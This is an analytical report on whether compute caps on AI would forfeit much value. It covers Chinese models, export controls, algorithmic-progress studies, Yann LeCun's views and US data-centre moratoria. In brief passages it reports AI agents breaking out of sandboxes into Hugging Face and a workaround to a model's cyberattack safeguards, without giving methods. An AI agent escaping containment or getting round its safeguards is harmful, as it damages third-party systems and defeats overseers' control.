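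Most of V3's savings came from a few techniques. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, and it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which raises the H800's peak speed by about half. It compressed the data that the model stores about earlier text, and it wrote low-level code to manage communication over the H800's slow links between chips. Only the last of these was plainly a response to the controls, and the others would save any developer money.

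R1 looks like the strongest evidence for progress through new methods. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3, using problems whose answers a computer could check. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of this step at $294,000, for about a twentieth of the chip-hours used to train V3. But DeepSeek needed V3 as a starting point. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. DeepSeek also knew the method could work, because OpenAI had released o1 four months before R1.

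The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later evaluated DeepSeek's models and found them behind American models in performance, security, adoption and cost, although DeepSeek's reputation was strongest on cost.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. The Information reported that it beat GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on the coding leaderboard mentioned earlier, run by the company Arena. But Moonshot wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

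How far K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol depends on the test. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored 57.1, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

The gap was much wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, reports how models performed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven. When tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript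 in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 on average. The institutes called these results preliminary, and they tested the American models with their safeguards switched off.

Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips, the amount of text or the chip-hours it used for K3's main pretraining run, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explanation of the model's training. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud. Several sources said these were H200s, from the generation before Blackwell. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal.

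K3's training compute can still be roughly estimated. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that K3's predecessor, K2, used 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining would have taken about 1 × 10^25 FLOP with the same amount of text, or 2 × 10^25 with twice as much. Running 20,000 H200s for three months at a third of their peak speed would give about 5 × 10^25. So K3 probably used between half and two and a half times as much compute as GPT-4, and at most a tenth of the estimates for Claude Mythos. Chips that Moonshot used elsewhere could raise the total.

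Moonshot says K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, describes several changes that produce the gain. Ordinary attention relates each word to every earlier word, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead keep a fixed-size summary, so doubling the text only doubles the work. K3's layers can also read the output of much earlier layers directly. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with this change alone matched the old design's performance with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. For each token, K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 subnetworks, known as experts. Several of its techniques extend ones that DeepSeek had published.

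K3's gains came from more compute as well as better methods. If K3 trained on as much text as K2, Moonshot used 3.3 times the compute, 2.5 times as efficiently, for an eightfold rise in effective compute. Measured in logarithms, more than half of that rise came from the extra compute. If K3 trained on twice as much text, the share was two-thirds. In its technical report, Moonshot argues for scale, warning that open models have stayed near a trillion parameters while developers refined the later stages of training, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen if this continues. In *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure that K3 was much better in practice than one would expect of a Kimi model that size. K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

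The controls did hurt Moonshot in one visible way. K3 attracted so many users that the company ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as having said earlier in the year that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", which forced it to focus on research and efficiency.

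### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

The chip limit was leaky, so DeepSeek's results don't show that a compute limit lowers a developer's score on a broad index by only a few points. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began, and DeepSeek could use it for research. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official thought the chips were in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

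Kratsios made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July. He said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu reports. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwells. Someone familiar with the company confirmed to Bloomberg that it had access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia but did not say whether it bought or rented them. American rules forbid a Chinese company from buying the chips but generally allow it to rent time on chips abroad. The Commerce Department has opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

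### Learning from American models

Chinese developers may also have saved compute by distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger ones. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, but he published no evidence. Mowshowitz thought distillation had clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese companies advance only by copying. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its own model.

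Distillation can save far more compute than the 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot reports. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. But a developer needs a strong teacher first, and distillation alone does not make the new model better than its teacher.

Leaks and distillation both make the controls appear to slow progress less than a cap on everyone would. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could rent a larger cluster in Thailand or copy a model that someone else had trained above the limit. Differences in funding have the opposite effect, because Chinese developers have much less money and some of their lag would exist without the controls. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute and MiniMax spent $141 million, over periods roughly comparable to the year in which OpenAI spent $5 billion. The whole gap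 between K3 and Fable 5 can be attributed to the controls only if Moonshot would have caught up without them, and nobody knows whether it would have.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure better methods as gains in algorithmic efficiency, by the compute they save. The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the passage of time acts like extra resources:

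L = a / N_eff^α + b / D_eff^β, with N_eff = N·e^(gt) and D_eff = D·e^(ht).

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants to estimate. If g and h are positive, models of the same size trained on the same amount of data get better each year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the sum of g and h is the yearly growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Qureshi used the same rate to argue that limits are futile.

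V3 is close to this trend. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the trend would cut the compute needed nearly sixfold, and V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but V3 is weak evidence that chip scarcity produced better methods than the field would have found anyway.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two figures similar to Ho's, a guess of fourfold a year from Amodei and an estimate of threefold a year from open models. However, Ho reports in the Epoch AI article that the uncertainty ranges of published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and that a critic thought Ho's 2024 figure might be up to nine times too fast. Ho's best guess for all of training is now tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

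A more basic problem is that the method assumes a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The simple value model at the start of the report made the same assumption when it multiplied efficiency by compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by experiment.

They first took a small modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped individual parts for older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most parts saved less than a factor of two. Together, and compared with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, the improvements saved a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. Then they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to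 the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a typical notable model, progress since the LSTM came to a factor of 3,360:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 times |

The first two rows depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain, measured on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research might produce a total saving of only about twentyfold.

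The experiments used around 10^18 FLOP or less, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating by four or more powers of ten. They also left out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Gundlach's total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's trend implies for roughly the same period, and better data may explain part of the difference.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection and tested the resulting small models on simple questions. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, well below Ho's rate. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. The researchers suspect that careful filtering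 matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text, and that better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible.

These results weaken a common version of the stall claim, that progress now comes from algorithms instead of compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. The 63% comes from using a good older method at larger and larger scale, so more compute delivered that growth.

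### Do new methods need large experiments?

A compute cap could affect the use of AI methods without affecting their discovery, or the reverse. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much compute it takes to find new methods. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, so he had reason to hope that caps would slow research.

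Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining that Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute for V3's final run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. He estimated that a compute cap set at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100 chips, would still have allowed half of the experiments. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

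Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later checks that an idea works at scale. Those could take a lot of compute, given how small a share of research spending goes to final runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite mistake may be worse. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers under a tight cap would drop an idea that looks modest in a small test, even if it would prove transformative in a large one. The transformer would have passed such a test, since even at 10^15 FLOP it was about six times as efficient as the LSTM. But Barnett's list contains only ideas that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many a cap would have hidden.

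Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett estimates that if this growth continued, the typical such innovation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A strict cap would then restrict research more than his historical count suggests. But researchers short of compute would probably stop bad experiments earlier and look for ideas that work at small scale.

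Economic models don't settle whether better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily research labour can replace research compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more or cleverer researchers could make up for having fewer chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The answer depends almost entirely on whether progress requires experiments at the frontier, which is disputed.

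*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts the length of task that AI can complete. Its main model assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research, and in that model halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. If researchers' labour is also an input, the cut is about 45%. Because the main model assumes that methods depend on compute, it can't be evidence that they do.

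### Whether better methods rescue the loss claim

The possibilities differ in what a cap on the size of training runs would forfeit and in how much of the claim that AI scaling has stalled someone could consistently believe.

| How new methods depend on compute | What the cap forfeits | What the speaker can still say |
|---|---|---|
| They take little compute to find or to use | Almost nothing | Compute no longer matters much |
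| They are cheap to find but pay off in large runs | Much of their value | More compute is wasted on old methods only |
| They take large experiments to find | Their value, and some ideas that nobody finds | More compute is wasted on old methods only |

Someone in the top row can say that scaling has stalled and that a cap is pointless, but not that the cap would be ruinous. In the other rows, the loss can be large, but only because compute still helps when developers combine it with something new. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has the training compute to use them. Under a cap, further discoveries would then add nothing until the limit rose. An opponent of limits could cite this model to show that caps would cause large losses, but could not also claim that scaling has stalled.

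The middle row probably fits the record best. The transformer cost little to invent, and its advantage grew as developers scaled it. Reasoning training was cheap for DeepSeek once it had V3. The strongest evidence for the top row comes from better data. Researchers can test a text filter on small models. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. But nobody outside the companies has run the comparison at frontier scale, where it would matter for a cap.

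How much value a cap would forfeit also depends on its level. V3, R1 and, if the estimate above is right, K3 would all have been legal under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. That much compute, with some help from American models, was enough to come within three points of Fable 5 on a broad index, but not to match the best American models at long, autonomous cyberattacks. If the difference in compute explains this gap, such a cap would forfeit little for ordinary users and more on the hardest tasks, some of which are also the most dangerous.

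Moonshot doesn't seem to think its methods can replace compute. It is already discussing K4, a significantly larger model than K3, and The Information reports that Moonshot would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it.

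## Yann LeCun's case against language models and against a slowdown

Yann LeCun disagrees with Moonshot and its American rivals, which differ on how to build language models but agree on building them. He thinks no amount of compute will take language models to human-level intelligence, yet he also opposes slowing AI development. He repeated both views throughout 2026, sometimes in the same talk, so the apparent contradiction can't come from combining remarks from different speakers or dates.

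LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025, and he now chairs AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which has raised about $1 billion to develop a different kind of model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun is selling an alternative to the models he criticises.

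### What language models lack

LeCun gave his fullest technical argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because the number of words is limited, so the model can give each one a probability. Video is harder because even a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,000 forms.

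That number is weaker evidence than it seems. A passage of a hundred words can take something like 10^500 forms, and language models cope by predicting one word at a time. Developers have tried the same with video, cutting each frame into small squares and treating the squares as words. LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because much of the detail in the next frame can't be determined from the earlier ones, and a model that tries to predict it learns little of interest.

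His second complaint, made at Brown University on 1 April, is that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which he said "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). People plan in unfamiliar situations by imagining what each action would lead to. A pure language model produces one word after another without comparing outcomes. Some newer systems generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best, which LeCun considers a very primitive form of search.

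The third limit is the cost of correcting models. Developers pay experts to write good answers for a model to imitate, but experts cannot cover every question people might ask. A model can therefore answer one question well and fail on a slightly different version of it.

As evidence, LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that no robot could do what an untrained ten-year-old can, and that no car could drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This shows that AI still can't handle the physical world, but not that language models are the reason, since by his own account no other method has produced such a robot either.

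### World models

A world model, as LeCun defines it, predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. AMI Labs is building such models on a design he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input such as a video frame.

A JEPA has two parts, which the developer trains together. An encoder E turns each input x into an embedding s, and a predictor P works out the next embedding from the current one and the action a:

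s(t) = E(x(t)), and prediction = P(s(t), a(t)).

Training reduces the gap between this prediction and E(x(t+1)), the embedding of what actually happened next. The model doesn't have to reproduce the next frame, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the positions of its molecules.

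The main difficulty is what he calls collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same embedding. The predictor is then always right but the model has learned nothing, so training has to force the encoder to keep as much information as it can.

A machine plans with such a model by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to a goal state, so it can reject a bad plan before acting. If this works, it would answer his second complaint. LeCun admits that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text. At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

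### How much of a stall he claims

At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, LeCun called language models useful, and superhuman at translation and some coding, but said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). He doesn't say that they have stopped improving. Andreessen's claim of a ceiling was about how little the latest models had gained, while LeCun's is about the limit of the whole approach, and models could still be improving quickly while far below that limit.

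At UN Open Source Week, LeCun said that language models need enormous compute because they have to be very large to store so much knowledge (Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). By that reasoning, a larger model should store more. But he told Manyika that reaching advanced machine intelligence was "not a question of scaling up or engineering resources".

Constantin reports that he also told CNBC in June that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. This fits with his praise for the models, since companies can sell a useful product too cheaply. But he can't consistently do what Sacks did in May and count the current spending on language models as value that a slowdown would destroy.

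### The limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

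Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It replied that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that applying this standard for suspending access to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 had already returned for a group of American organisations (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026).

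While the order was in force, LeCun told VivaTech that it was like banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said (Kitson 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). The comparison fits his view of language models, which he had described at an AI summit in India as "mostly information retrieval systems" descended from the press, libraries and search engines (French Tech Journal). A press is valuable because people can read what it prints, and that value doesn't depend on presses improving. Someone can therefore think language models will never reach human-level intelligence and still object strongly to cutting people off from them.

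But the order covered only the two newest models, and Anthropic's others stayed available. For 18 days, customers had to use the next best model they could get instead of Fable 5. If language models mostly retrieve what people already know, an older one should retrieve nearly as much, so those customers lost little. LeCun seems to have accepted this, since Kitson reports that he did not expect the ban to have much effect. His analogy is a much better argument against a lasting ban on language models in general.

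### What he said against slowing down

Amodei called for slower frontier development in September, and LeCun replied in October. In an interview dated 1 October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had acted out of control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents had done what they were asked and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that talk of AI killing everyone was terrible marketing.

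Eleven days later in Seoul, he opposed slowing AI development outright. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge. He said it isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many fields. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

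These are all arguments that a slowdown is unnecessary, and none includes an estimate of what it would cost. The comparison with jets is an odd argument against regulation, because regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. When LeCun warns of a great loss, he is usually talking about access. He told the UN audience that banning open-source AI would be extremely dangerous for democracy and culture, because people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and a handful of companies would control all of them. That loss would be political and cultural, so estimates of economic growth neither support nor refute his warning.

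### The reconciliation, limit by limit

LeCun's two views are consistent if the stall is in language models and the value at stake is in world models and open access. Whether they are consistent depends on which limit on AI is proposed.

| Limit | Effect on world models | Effect on open access |
|---|---|---|
| Cap above today's largest training runs | None for now | Only on a shared model that outgrows the cap |
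| Pause on training above a stated level | None below that level | Existing open models stay available |
| Pause on all general AI progress | Stops the research | Existing open models stay available |
| Required safety tests before release | Depends on which models count | Severe if capable open models fail |
| Limits on who may use a model | None | Direct |

By a rough calculation, a cap at 10^27 FLOP would probably not constrain AMI Labs' world-model research. If the company spent its whole $1 billion renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2.40 an hour and ran them at a third of their peak speed, it would get about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at the bottom of the range of estimates for Claude Mythos. But companies don't spend everything on one run. Z.ai and MiniMax reported using 12% to 23% of their research compute for final runs. At those shares, AMI Labs' final run would use roughly 6 × 10^25 to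 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of the cap.

A cap could matter later if world models follow the same path as the transformer, which took little compute to invent but proved its value in large training runs. LeCun could then say that a cap would forfeit a great deal, but he would have to drop the idea that the problem isn't one of scale.

A cap on language models might even help LeCun. At VivaTech he complained that every company was poaching the same engineers and chasing the same benchmarks, so none had room to try anything else. If he is right, slowing the race would free some of those engineers. A pause on all general progress would stop AMI Labs too, so that is the limit he has the most reason to oppose on grounds of lost research.

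A compute cap that leaves LeCun's new method unaffected could still hold back his other project. He is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to train one open language model across many countries. Each participant trains on its own data and machines and shares only the resulting parameters. LeCun hopes the model could outperform those of the leading companies. Unless better data largely makes up for less compute, it would need about as much compute as theirs, and a cap just above today's largest runs would soon restrict it.

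### Rules on open weights

On 22 November, LeCun attacked Amodei on X over a video of his testimony to the US Senate. The hearing took place on 25 July 2023 (凤凰网, 2026, *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人*). Amodei had told senators that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands". LeCun wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating the risks since GPT-2 to get open models outlawed and keep control himself (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

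The GPT-2 example is somewhat persuasive. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, the company held back the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's output, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size. Those scores are a fair reason to distrust the 2019 warning, but they aren't evidence about models that can break into computer networks.

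Amodei wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and Faisal reports that the company wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. LeCun's charge therefore misdescribes what Anthropic asks for, but it is more plausible as a prediction of the effect of such tests. A company can put filters around a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so a sensible test would have to examine it without them. A capable open model could therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed one passed.

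How much such a rule would forfeit depends on how many models fail the tests. If LeCun is right that language models mostly repeat what is in the library, few should fail, and Tapestry and its users would lose little beyond the cost of testing. The rule would do the damage he fears only if the tests were badly designed or the models were more capable than he says. He assured his audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but users can reverse the fine-tuning when the weights are open.

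### Mathematics and software

In Seoul, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, telling the UN audience that language models can invent new things in those fields "a little bit". That now looks like a serious understatement. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and had no existing proof for a model to reproduce. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the result among many other proofs.

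He has two explanations for the exception. In Seoul he said that code and mathematics are predictable sequences, but that is hard to reconcile with a proof that no one had found for over 160 years. His explanation to the UN is much better. A computer can automatically check whether a program or theorem that a model writes is correct.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a perfect checker lets it try 100 times and keep any answer that passes, which raises its chance of success to 63%. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%. The developer can also raise the 1% by training the model on the answers that passed. Without a checker, the 500 answers are no use because nobody knows which is right. In most other fields, a person has to judge each answer or wait to see what happens.

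LeCun had told Manyika months earlier that programs and proofs were different because a computer could check them, so he wasn't inventing an excuse after the fact. GPT-6 Astra improved a lot in mathematics and only a little in medicine, which is roughly what he should expect, but it also barely improved in software engineering, where a computer can check the work.

The reply supports LeCun's view of human-level intelligence better than his view of what limits on AI would forfeit. Where answers can be checked automatically, more compute allows more attempts and more training, so a tight cap on compute would forfeit real discoveries made by language models. Checkable work is a sizable part of the economy, including much of software and a good part of AI research, where experiments often end in a measurable score. LeCun can answer that choosing which experiment to run has no automatic check,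 and he may be right.

Success at hacking can also be checked, because an attack either gets into the system or fails. LeCun's assurance that current AI mostly replays old knowledge is therefore weakest for hacking, one of the abilities that worry regulators most. He responded to the Hugging Face break-in by saying that better sandboxes would have prevented it, which is also a reason to require companies to build them.

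## The data-centre restrictions of 2026 and the value of existing models

LeCun compared language models to the printing press, which would be valuable even if it never improved. Other writers extend this to the whole industry and argue that most of AI's value will come from using existing models. On that view, a cap on new training runs would forfeit little. But the limits that American voters and governors introduced in 2026 were on data centres, which companies use to run models as well as to train them.

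### The local votes

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election-tracking site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 results in favour of limits. The often-repeated figure of "40 of 41" is accurate, but it combines results of very different weight.

| Result | Number |
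|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved, such as bans on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums approved | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter-approval rules and financial guarantees approved | 5 |
| Rezonings and other permissions for particular sites defeated | 6 |
| Non-binding votes that went against data centres | 9 |

Seventeen of the 40 were bans, and nine had no legal force. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where four towns banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In one of those towns, Sunbury, the measure put a $2 billion Amazon project at risk (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth*).

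The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected by 325 to 105 a measure requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre the city had already cleared the way for. The mayor, who opposed the measure, denied that the vote was simply about data centres, so Harwood is weak evidence that any town wanted more of them.

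*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters had favoured limits in 46 of the 47 such measures decided that year by 13 November. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics also counted 46 measures that "stall development". If these are the same 46, that description is too strong, because the total includes the non-binding votes. Towns in three states scheduled four more measures for December. The strictest, in Hollis, Maine, is a 180-day moratorium on any data centre of 2,500 square feet or more, about the size of a large house.

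### State pauses

On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for up to a year for new projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. Large electricity users in the state, including data centres, were then seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature had already passed a freeze lasting until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

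Texas matters more, because it has more planned capacity than any other state. In August the grid operator began auditing requests to connect to the grid, and on 21 September the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits. Oregon has extended an earlier freeze on state land to air and water permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls this a de facto moratorium.

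The election brought in governors who want to go further. According to Stock and Thornton, the winners in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause construction statewide, and those in New York and Oregon had promised to prolong existing pauses. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Maine's incoming governor has also called for a pause. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that Gina Hinojosa pledged an "immediate moratorium" in Texas until the legislature protects residents. The new governors may settle for less than they promised.

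Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and these complaints don't depend on whether AI scaling has stalled. The federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is more clearly about AI. It would pause data centres above 20 megawatts that use high-performance racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities for developing or operating AI models at scale, until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. The bill would therefore restrict running models as well as training them. It has won little support in Congress.

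### How much capacity is at stake

About 40% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause building, according to figures Stock and Thornton took from the market intelligence company Cleanview. A pause could affect up to that much capacity, but how much it would delay depends on which projects still need permits. The best estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data centres site by site.

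Two days before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) wrote for the firm in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that the 2027 boom was largely safe, because builders had already started about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 largest states. Builders had not started most of the 62.2 gigawatts due nationally in 2028. If every candidate who wanted a pause won, their states would contain about 30 gigawatts of that capacity.

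In September the firm estimated that earlier local restrictions covered roughly 20 gigawatts but were delaying only 1.5, because most projects had legal protection or would not need the paused approval until after the pause. If the new state pauses affected the same share, they would delay about 2 of the 30 gigawatts. If they delayed all 30 beyond 2028, the country would still add about 32 gigawatts that year, close to what the 20 largest states expect in 2027. So the worst case in these figures is that building stops accelerating.

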